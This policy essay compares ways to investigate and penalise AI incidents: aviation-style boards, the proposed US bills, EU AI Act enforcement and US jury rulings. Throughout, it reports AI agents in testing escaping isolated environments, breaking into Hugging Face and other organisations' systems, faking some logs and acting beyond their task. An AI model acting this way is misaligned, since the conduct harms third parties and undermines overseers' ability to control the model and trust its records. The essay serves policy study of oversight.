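Most mistakes in aviation do not end in a crash, and nobody would learn from them if the people involved kept quiet. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report such mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system because NASA has no power over their licences. It removes names from the reports before sharing what it learns.

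A person who files a report within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspension if the violation was not deliberate and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. Even when it waives the penalty, the FAA may record that the person broke a rule.

A legislature could copy this for AI developers by waiving the fine for a company that promptly reported an accidental loss of control, while leaving any breach on the public record. The waiver would need different conditions, because a pilot may make one serious mistake in five years, but OpenAI has reportedly lost control of its agents dozens of times in testing. If a few of those incidents had been breaches, the company would have lost its immunity almost at once under a five-year rule.

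### Three premises

The argument for keeping sanctions away from the investigator goes roughly as follows:

- Learning from an incident requires candour from the people involved.
- Fear of punishment makes them less candid.
- Other bodies can prove fault by their own means.
- Therefore the investigator should not punish.

How much investigators need candour from witnesses depends on what they want to know. A crash leaves wreckage and recorders that they can study without anyone's help. AI developers can keep even fuller records, since agents write out much of their reasoning and a company can store every command they run. Investigators may learn more about what the agents did from those records than from any interview. But the records cannot show why on-call staff thought in June that OpenAI's hacking test could continue. Investigators depend even more on candour to learn about near misses,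 because when a model almost escapes, there is no victim to report it.

Employees and companies have different reasons to withhold information from a board. An engineer who expects to be quoted in a lawsuit will say little, but she may say more if the board promises confidentiality. AI engineers have no licence to lose, but they could lose their jobs, so a board would also need to protect them from their employer. A company's lawyers worry about damages, investors and half a dozen other authorities, so knowing that the board cannot fine the company reassures them very little.

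Companies sometimes talk even to an investigator who can take them to court, as OpenAI apparently did when it told California about losses of control it had not made public. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that companies disclose information when an investigator has legal powers, and individuals do so when they are protected. If so, a board would need both legal powers and protections for individuals.

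The premise about other bodies transfers least easily to AI. After a crash, the FAA has its own inspectors, and victims' lawyers can hire engineers to examine the wreckage. Outsiders investigating an AI developer usually have no such physical evidence. If a board gathered the only usable copy of the logs and kept it secret, nobody else could prove a breach. State attorneys general can subpoena the original logs and emails, so the premise can hold for AI, but only if giving a document to the board doesn't stop others from obtaining it and the logs still exist when others ask for them.

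The argument is therefore a good reason to deny the board the power to fine, but not a reason to hide the evidence from the people who have that power.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried an NTSB-style board for computer systems. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022 on President Biden's orders, with members from government and industry. No statute established the board, and it had no subpoena power. Herr (2024) told a Senate committee not to regard this as the board's final form, because aviation's first investigating body dated from the 1920s and the NTSB took its present shape only in the 1970s.

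The board's best-known report, published in April 2024, examined a breach of Microsoft's Exchange Online email service. Hackers linked to China had broken in the previous summer and read the messages of senior American officials. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate public account of the theft uncorrected for months. Microsoft changed the account only after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

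A board with no power to punish got Microsoft to correct a false statement about its own security. But Microsoft had cooperated voluntarily, and it sells a great deal to the federal government. A company that sold less to the government could have refused.

DHS had asked Congress to fix this a year earlier. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have put the board into law and given it subpoena power, while encouraging companies to cooperate voluntarily. The board would first have asked a company for information, and no government could have taken enforcement action against that company using what it learned solely from a voluntary answer. If the answer was inadequate, the board's federal members could have approved a subpoena by a two-thirds vote. Information obtained by subpoena would not have had this protection.

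The draft also met the condition about keeping evidence available. It would have barred other investigators and people suing the company from obtaining only the material created for the board. They could still have obtained documents the company wrote in the ordinary course of business, even if it had given copies to the board.

One exception would cause trouble in an AI case. The government could have used voluntary evidence to investigate or prosecute anyone suspected of having "committed" the cyber incident, provided it did not disclose the submission itself. The drafters were presumably thinking of a company that had been hacked. In July 2026 the intruders were OpenAI's own agents. If a developer "commits" what its agents do, OpenAI would have lost much of the protection meant to encourage it to submit evidence. A statute for AI would have to specify in advance whether a developer "commits"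 its agents' actions.

Congress did not pass the draft. In January 2025 the Trump administration's DHS dissolved the board with a memo that ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese government-backed intrusion into American telephone companies. Four Democratic senators later asked the department to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*. The NTSB, by contrast, exists by statute, so abolishing it would take an act of Congress.

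### Proposals for AI

Democratic Senator Ed Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on 24 September 2026. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses and gaps in regulators' oversight. Its staff would include engineers and digital forensics experts. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* says the bill would also create a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, similar to aviation's.

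A rival proposal came from the House on 18 November. The ROOT CAUSE Act, by Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. The board would sit within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS (Infosecurity Magazine, *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*). It would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases (ExecutiveGov, *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*).

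Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a stronger regime in which a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it.

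| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act | Ortega's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | An independent board of five, with at most three from one party | A board inside CISA | A government agency |
| What starts a case | A hack by AI agents, a near miss or a systemic weakness | A majority vote to examine a major cyber incident | An event that weakens a claim in the developer's national security case |
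| How it gets evidence | Subpoenas | Rules on access to information, written into the bill | Access to the model, documents and test results |
| What follows | A public report with recommendations | Recommendations | Security improvements that developers must make |

Markey's board would resemble the NTSB most closely. The House version would belong to DHS, which dissolved the last board. A statute would at least prevent DHS from dissolving the new one by memo, although the president might be able to dismiss the members of either board. Ortega's agency could order every relevant developer to improve its security, so companies would have more to fear from its findings. An order to fix a weakness can cost a company more than a fine, even though it does not penalize past conduct.

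Both bills are about cyberattacks, so they leave out many other ways a model can go wrong. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. The department said the episode had not compromised its systems. This was a loss of control involving a federal website, but not really a cyberattack, and it is unclear whether Markey's board could have examined it even as a near miss. Ortega's trigger would cover more kinds of failure, but he designed it for publicly released models, and an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

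In the meantime, Hoefer writes, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report incidents to officials. House Democrats have discussed a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to IAPP. Such a committee could question executives quickly and in public, but its members would be politicians, who might choose cases for publicity.

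A common objection to all such boards is that they are too slow. "The timelines alone would make a 'cyber NTSB' almost impossible," Tatyana Bolton said in R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?*, before the Cyber Safety Review Board existed. The Boeing investigation took almost 18 months. OpenAI shut down its research model and changed its monitoring within weeks of the July attack, so a report that took as long as Boeing's would describe systems that no longer existed.

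The NTSB partly makes up for the slowness of its investigations by issuing urgent recommendations before they finish. Five weeks after the collision near Washington, it issued urgent recommendations about helicopter routes, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The full report followed in early 2026. An AI board could also warn other developers about a dangerous test set-up long before it had worked out why managers allowed it.

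### The Hugging Face incident before a board

Suppose Congress had passed Markey's bill before July 2026 and added the NTSB's rules on parties and damages suits. Hugging Face is not a federal system, and lawyers could argue about whether it is critical infrastructure. But many developers get models and data from its platform, so the board could probably have opened a case about weaknesses in the AI supply chain.

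The board would first have told OpenAI and Hugging Face to preserve their records. A House bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make preserving forensic records a legal duty (Nextgov, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). Both companies would then have sent engineers as parties to the investigation. Investigators could have checked OpenAI's logs, some of which the agents had faked, against Hugging Face's own record of the attack.

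The board could have used subpoenas to examine what OpenAI's invited researchers had agreed not to examine. Its investigators could have read what the team that noticed the message board in May told its managers, and interviewed the staff who let the test continue after the alarm on 27 June. Within weeks, the board might have urged every developer to monitor agents' reasoning during hacking tests.

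Following the model of the Boeing finding, a board might have found that the probable cause of the agents' intrusion was OpenAI's failure to monitor the tests and to ensure that earlier warnings reached the people who could stop the tests. The board could have added, as a contributing factor, that no public body was responsible for checking.

It would also have had to decide what to do with the evidence.

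| Material | What the board would do with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence of events from late May, and what each team knew | Publish it | Other developers can look for the same weaknesses |
| Records of what the agents did | Publish them without stolen credentials or unrepaired software flaws | Outside researchers can check the board's conclusions |
| Signs that somebody deliberately destroyed logs or lied to investigators | Pass them to a prosecutor | Concealment would defeat any investigation |
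| A list of the original logs and emails | Give it to prosecutors who ask | They can subpoena the documents themselves |
| Interviews with staff, and their names | Withhold them | Employees in the next case will be more willing to talk |
| The models' design and the contents of the stolen repositories | Withhold them | They are trade secrets or belong to other people |

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for the agents' activity records to be released for independent study, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*. Staff messages are more sensitive, as are cockpit voice recordings. The NTSB is not allowed to release those recordings, but it publishes transcripts of the relevant parts. An AI board could do the same with the on-call team's messages, identifying people only by their roles.

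The board would find it harder than aviation investigators do to decide what to send to a prosecutor. In aviation, the FBI takes the lead if the US attorney general decides that a crash may have been an intentional crime. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, and Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found no clear answer on whether existing law applies to a company whose agents break into somebody else's systems. The board would therefore not know which of its facts were evidence of an offence. It could avoid guessing by referring only concealment and deliberate wrongdoing, and prosecutors could pursue everything else through their own subpoenas.

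State attorneys general might also be able to use the board's report. The NTSB's rule keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, but a state that sues a developer under SB 53 is seeking a civil penalty. If Congress copied the rule word for word, an attorney general could argue that it did not apply, though the ordinary rules of evidence might still keep the report out. OpenAI's lawyers would notice this risk before the first interview. Congress would do better to specify whether a state may use the board's conclusions, and to protect the interviews either way.

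### A cause is not a breach

The most serious objection is that such a board might explain an incident thoroughly without ever saying whether the company broke a promise. Markey's bill requires the board to work "without assigning legal fault or liability". An incident can also occur without a breach. The July agents escaped through software flaws that nobody knew about, which could have happened even at a company that had kept every promise.

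Investigation boards that cannot punish have still come close to finding breaches. The NTSB compared what happened in Boeing's factory with Boeing's own written procedure and concluded that the company had not done enough to ensure that workers could follow it. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that a public statement by Microsoft was wrong. Neither board had to decide what the law required, but both reports showed that the company had fallen short of what it had said about itself.

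Congress could require the board to make this comparison. The board would quote each public commitment that bore on the incident and describe what the company did. For the July 2026 incident, it would print OpenAI's description of a "highly isolated environment" beside the record of how the agents got out, and any earlier assurance of constant oversight beside the record of the missing monitors. A court would still decide whether those words amounted to a binding promise and what the penalty should be. The requirement seems compatible with Markey's wording, because comparing a company's words with its conduct does not assign liability.

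OpenAI would see the comparison as an accusation, and its engineers would become more careful about what they told the board. For public commitments, the comparison is probably still worth making, since anyone can already look up what the company promised. Judging a company against confidential internal rules that it had shared voluntarily would be riskier, because the next company might not share its own.

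These boards also act only after something has gone wrong, and no drafting can change that. A developer that promised outside testing and skipped it has broken its commitment even if the model never harms anyone. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a release without safeguards and involved no break-in, so neither of the boards proposed in Congress would have had an obvious reason to open a case.

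## Regulators that both investigate and fine

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (the EU's executive) can investigate a developer before anyone is harmed and fine it for breaches. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers and gathers the evidence. The Commission then decides whether there was a breach and how much to fine the company.

The Act covers companies that place a *general-purpose AI model*, one that can serve many products, on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model against theft.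 These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone over them until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

### From alert to judgment

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus, but left the procedure for general-purpose models as it was. The European Commission publishes the current provisions as *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detailed rules. An inquiry can go through these stages:

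1. The AI Office learns of a possible problem. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send it a *qualified alert* about a model if a simple majority of members agree, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The office can also act without an alert, for instance on an incident report, an employee's tip or a complaint from a business that builds on the model.
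2. The Commission requests documents and information under Article 91. The request must give its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.
3. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel.
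4. The Commission can request corrective measures under Article 93, up to withdrawing the model from the market. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.
5. If the Commission is considering a fine, it opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can then see the file, and has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence.
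6. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently.
7. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

An inquiry can skip some of these stages. The Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request even if it has not evaluated the company's model. It can also keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points at first sight to a breach. The EU regulation sets no time limit on such a measure, whereas a provisional order under the American FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 days.

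The Commission has unusually strong powers to evaluate models. It can demand the weights, the source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators looked at. METR had to negotiate for similar access at Anthropic, and still cannot see how the models are designed.

The European Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, but it has to consider any contract they had with a developer in the previous 12 months. The field is so small that this could exclude some of the best people. For example, the Commission's list of panel members includes Hjalmar Wijk, who co-wrote the independent report on the Hugging Face attack. Few people know more about the incident, but OpenAI could easily object to his appointment because his team accepted free use of its models.

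The AI Office has weaker powers to find out what people did. The 2026 amendments let it enter a company's premises in the EU, question staff there, order the company to keep its data and impose daily penalties until it cooperates. These powers cover only AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, not the models underneath them. To learn why on-call staff let OpenAI's hacking test continue in June, the office would have to write to the company, whose lawyers could draft the reply. The Commission could fine OpenAI for a misleading answer, but only if it discovered that the answer was misleading.

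Article 93 also has a gap. It lets the Commission make a company comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but not with the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission can require a new safeguard against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". It could restrict sales of the model instead, but that would be a drastic response to a failure such as not turning on a monitor.

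### What signing the code of practice changes

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

For a company under inquiry, signing the code mainly changes the standard the AI Office applies. A signatory can show that it kept the relevant commitment in the code. A company that did not sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and in its 2025 guidelines the Commission warned such companies to expect more requests for information. But signing is not a defence in itself. According to the recitals of the 2026 amendments, the code has "limited legal effect" and creates no presumption that a company complies with the Act.

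The code can also make a vague duty more definite. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of very capable models to test them, and a recital allows them to do so internally or through independent outsiders. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in November that the Act obliges these developers to use outside experts, but that firmer commitment is in the code, with some exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore find it hard to argue that testing by their own staff was enough, while Meta would have more room to make that argument.

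The Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack the day after discovering it. Commission officials said both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. OpenAI therefore seems to have met the deadline for the July attack, but it is less clear whether it should have reported what its staff saw in May.

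The European Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company infringed the AI Act, mishandled a request for information, ignored a corrective measure or refused access to a model. Breaking the code of practice is not enough on its own. When setting a fine, the Commission must take the company's commitments under the code into account, but Article 101 leaves open whether they should raise or lower the amount. A company that had kept nearly all of its commitments would ask for a lower fine, but the Commission could reasonably impose a higher one on a company that had signed for the publicity and then ignored the code.

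### The first requests

On 1 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests for information about safety and copyright to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. Accounts differ on when it sent the first requests. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August.

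Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company's lawyers. A company may decline to answer a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system. Article 91, which covers models, does not give companies that option, and the Commission can fine a company that does not reply.

According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring after release, and security, including whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Constantin cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) as reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both companies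 had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

Anthropic's incidents began when Irregular, a testing contractor, mistakenly left Claude connected to the real internet instead of confining it to a simulated network. Claude broke into the systems of three organisations, mostly by simple means such as exploiting weak passwords, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

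On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models caused them and which occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had been filing incident reports but that the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If she is right, even a truthful reply will be incomplete, and the AI Office will need the underlying logs.

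By then, Google had disclosed that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Virkkunen acknowledged that other developers had also had incidents, but named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the November questions.

The exchanges in October were not a formal investigation, although several news outlets described them as one. On 4 December the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies in December or January.

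### Does the Act reach models still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act does not apply to the incidents. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU and excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models still used only for such work. OpenAI never meant to sell the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

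The Commission reads the exclusion narrowly. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a slightly different account, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that they take effect once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They say the current rules leave Europeans unprotected during research and testing.

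The Commission's public argument has little support in the text. Coverage under Article 2 depends on whether a company puts a model on the EU market, and the article does not mention where an escaped model causes harm.

The Commission has two better arguments. First, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, took part in the attack. If OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU, the exclusion for models not yet on the market would not cover it. Second, Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources seem to have meant something similar when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI would answer that Article 55 covers only models placed on the market, which would exclude the research model however "development" is defined.

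The timing could also make a fine harder to impose, because the attack took place in July and the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. OpenAI's duties already existed in July, but its lawyers would surely argue that nobody may impose a penalty that was not available at the time. The Commission could avoid this argument by focusing on what the companies have done since August. KultureGeek reports that the Commission has asked how the companies changed their risk assessments after the incidents.

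### Why one body might do both jobs

The most practical reason to have one regulator both investigate and fine is the shortage of experts. A separate tribunal would need its own specialists to judge whether a developer had isolated its tests well enough, and few are available to hire. The AI Office has about 125 staff, and both Benifei and the researcher Harshvardhan Pandit told AFP that it needs more. It had added 38 people by the start of enforcement, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Dividing such a small staff between two bodies could leave both unable to do their jobs.

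A body that both investigates and fines also has more ways to end a case. An investigation board can only recommend that a company monitor its tests, whereas the Commission can accept the company's offer to do so, make it binding, and reopen the case if the company breaks the commitment. This is another way to make a voluntary promise enforceable. The company has a reason to make a serious offer because the same officials could otherwise propose a fine.

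Combining the tasks should also save time, because no case has to be handed over, but the record so far is mixed. The Commission sent its first requests within a month of gaining its powers. But it did not send OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents until three and a half months after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, and by early December it had not opened proceedings. Alabama's attorney general, who would have to go to court to get a penalty, had subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

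The clearest advantage of giving one regulator both powers is that everyone knows who is responsible. In the United States, the FTC and several state attorneys general are looking into overlapping parts of the same events, and each could reasonably leave a difficult question to another. In the EU, reporters could ask Virkkunen what the Commission knew and what it would do next. The disadvantage is that anyone who wants to stop a case needs to pressure only one institution.

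### The risk of prejudgment

Regulators tend to believe the cases they have built. Investigators begin with a suspicion, choose which documents to request and gradually form an explanation of what happened. By the time the company sees the case file, they may have defended that explanation to their superiors for a year. If they also help write the decision, the company has to persuade people who could agree with it only by admitting they were wrong.

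A mild form of this problem has already appeared in the AI Act inquiry. The Commission's spokesman has said publicly that the Act covers a loss of control during testing. If the case goes ahead, OpenAI will presumably dispute this, and the Commission will have to rule on a question it has already answered.

Prejudgment can also help a company. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Officials who had spent months discussing a company's safeguards and found them acceptable might later be slow to judge them negligent.

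The US Supreme Court considered this objection in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). A doctor had challenged the Wisconsin board that licensed physicians, which had investigated his practice and then planned a hearing at which its own members would decide whether to suspend his licence. The Court ruled unanimously for the board. It held that letting one body investigate and decide a case is not unconstitutional in itself, because courts presume that officials are honest. A challenger must show that the particular arrangement carries too great a risk of actual bias. The justices pointed out that a judge who finds enough evidence to issue an arrest warrant may still preside over the trial.

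*Withrow* shows that the arrangement can be lawful, not that it produces accurate decisions. The comparison with warrants also offers limited reassurance. A judge who signs a warrant has usually spent a short time on evidence that somebody else collected, whereas an agency may have directed the whole inquiry. Even judges may be influenced by their own earlier decisions. In a study by Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019), Swedish judges given written criminal cases were more likely to convict defendants whom they had themselves decided to detain before trial.

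The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires more separation between investigators and decision-makers than the US Constitution does. When the law requires a formal hearing, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide it or advise those who do. Investigators also may not supervise the official who hears the evidence. But the Act exempts agency heads from these rules. At the FTC, the commissioners vote to bring a complaint, an administrative law judge hears the evidence, and the same commissioners then decide any appeal.

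In 2015, Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, said that over nearly two decades the commissioners had sided with the agency's staff in every such appeal, overruling the judge whenever the judge had found no violation.

This pattern is consistent with prejudgment, but there are other explanations. Commissioners who bring only strong cases should usually win them, and they may legitimately read the law more broadly than the judge does. Strong cases alone don't explain the reversals as well, because the judge, who had heard the witnesses, had found against the agency. The commissioners reversed a judge again after Wright spoke. In 2016 they reinstated a data security complaint against the medical laboratory LabMD that the judge had dismissed the year before. A federal appeals court threw out their order in 2018 because it was too vague to enforce, but LabMD had already stopped operating.

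The Commission's rules for AI cases separate investigators from decision-makers less strictly than the American act does. They do not bar officials who ran an inquiry from drafting the final decision. In EU competition cases, a company can ask for an oral hearing before a hearing officer from outside the investigating department. The AI regulation does not provide for an oral hearing or a hearing officer. The commissioners as a group must normally approve a fine. Most of them will have had no involvement in the case, but they will depend heavily on what the AI Office tells them.

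### Full review by a court

European law relies mainly on the courts to correct a biased decision. The leading case is *Menarini* (2011). Italy's competition authority had fined Menarini Diagnostics €6 million for colluding with other sellers of diabetes tests. The company complained to the European Court of Human Rights that an administrative body had in effect convicted it of an offence without a fair trial.

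The court agreed that the fine was severe enough to count as a criminal penalty for the purposes of the right to a fair trial, but found by six votes to one that there was no violation. It held that an agency may impose such a fine as long as the company can then go to a court with *full jurisdiction*, which can examine every question of fact and law and overturn the decision in all respects. The dissenting judge thought the Italian courts had checked whether the authority acted lawfully without really deciding for themselves whether its decision was right.

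On paper, the AI Act meets the *Menarini* standard, because the Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines. In practice a company would start in the EU's General Court, where the judges mostly consider the objections it raises. They would not hold a de novo trial, in which the Commission would have to prove its case again from the beginning. (The United States has recently put tighter limits on fines that agencies impose themselves.)

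The EU courts sometimes overturn very large fines. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its dominant position. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014, but reconsidered after an appeal and annulled it in 2022, and the Court of Justice confirmed the annulment in 2024. The case is good evidence that the courts seriously review the Commission's fines, and that this review can take 15 years. If a court took that long to correct a mistake about an AI model, the developer would probably have stopped using the model long before.

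Judicial review is also narrower for some measures that could hurt a developer more than a fine. The court has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can decide them afresh. But if the Commission orders a company to withdraw a model, the court can only annul the order as unlawful, not substitute a milder one. Judges may also hesitate to second-guess a technical finding, such as whether a test environment was secure enough.

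This makes fairness inside the Commission more important than *Menarini* alone would suggest. The Commission could assign the drafting of the decision to officials who took no part in the inquiry, and let a hearing officer question both sides in person. It could make both changes by amending its own implementing regulation, with the member states' approval, without reopening the AI Act. The AI Office would have to spare a few specialists for the second team, which would be difficult for an office of 125 people. The changes would also add weeks to a case, but that is short compared with the years a disputed fine can spend in court.

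## Prosecutors who must prove the breach in court

In the European Union, the Commission can fine a developer, which can then challenge the fine in court. American governments usually have to go to court first. An official investigates and sues if they conclude that there was a breach, but that conclusion has no legal force. A judge or jury hears both sides and decides whether there was a breach, and the court sets any penalty. In a civil case, where the government seeks money or an order rather than a conviction, it usually has to show that a breach more likely than not occurred.

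California chose this design for SB 53, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act chose it for that bill's fines. For some breaches Congress has no alternative, because the US Constitution requires a jury.

### What a federal agency may decide by itself

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law", roughly the kinds of case that English courts once decided with juries. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, accused a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, of misleading investors. It heard the case itself, found against him, and fined him and his firm $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the amendment entitled him to a jury.

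The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the remedy mattered most to the justices. A civil penalty punishes the wrongdoer rather than restoring what someone lost, and courts with juries historically imposed such punishment. The SEC's claim also closely resembled fraud, one of the oldest common-law claims. Agencies may decide some disputes over "public rights" without a jury, such as those about taxes, immigration and patents, but the Court refused to extend that exception to a claim so much like fraud.

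A federal AI regulator would meet the same obstacle if it fined a developer for lying about its safeguards. A fine for filing an incident report late would be more likely to stand without a jury trial, since the common law had no duty to file such reports. In 1977 the Supreme Court let the government fine employers for breaking workplace safety rules without a jury, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision. A general duty to test models with reasonable care is harder to classify, because it resembles negligence, which juries have decided for centuries.

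The Court's next decision gave agencies a way to take part. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, had ordered four carriers to pay about $196 million in total over their handling of customers' location data. A carrier that receives such an order can pay and appeal to a court that mostly accepts the FCC's view of the facts, or it can do nothing. If it does nothing, the Justice Department has five years to sue for the money and must prove the whole case from scratch at trial, with a jury if the carrier wants one. AT&T paid its $57 million and then argued that the whole process violated the Seventh Amendment.

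On 4 June 2026 the Court ruled against AT&T by eight votes to one. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a jury trial can come late in a dispute, as long as it comes before anyone's obligations are finally settled. A carrier that ignores the FCC's order owes no interest or penalty for not paying, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) says that, on the Court's reading, the orders merely state the FCC's views.

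Together the two cases give Congress a fairly clear set of choices for a future AI regulator.

| What the regulator would do | Is it constitutional? |
|---|---|
| Find that a developer lied about its safeguards, fine it and collect the money | No, after *Jarkesy* |
| Fine a developer for missing a filing deadline and collect the money | Unsettled, though the 1977 decision helps |
| Announce a breach and a fine that the developer can ignore until a jury decides | Yes, after *FCC v. AT&T* |
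| Let the developer choose between an agency hearing and a court | Probably, because a developer that chose the agency would be giving up its jury |
| Sue the developer in court and prove the breach there | Yes |

A regulator modelled on the FCC could hold an informal hearing and publish a reasoned finding long before any trial. Customers, investors and state officials could read that finding even if the developer never paid. But the regulator would have to win in court before it could treat an unpaid order as a first offence and fine the developer more heavily for a second, as New York's RAISE Act allows after repeated violations.

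The Congressional Research Service says more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit. Many agencies would then depend on the Justice Department, which could decline a case because it lacked staff or had other priorities. Congress could avoid this by letting agencies' own lawyers sue, which would also keep each case with people who had worked on it from the start.

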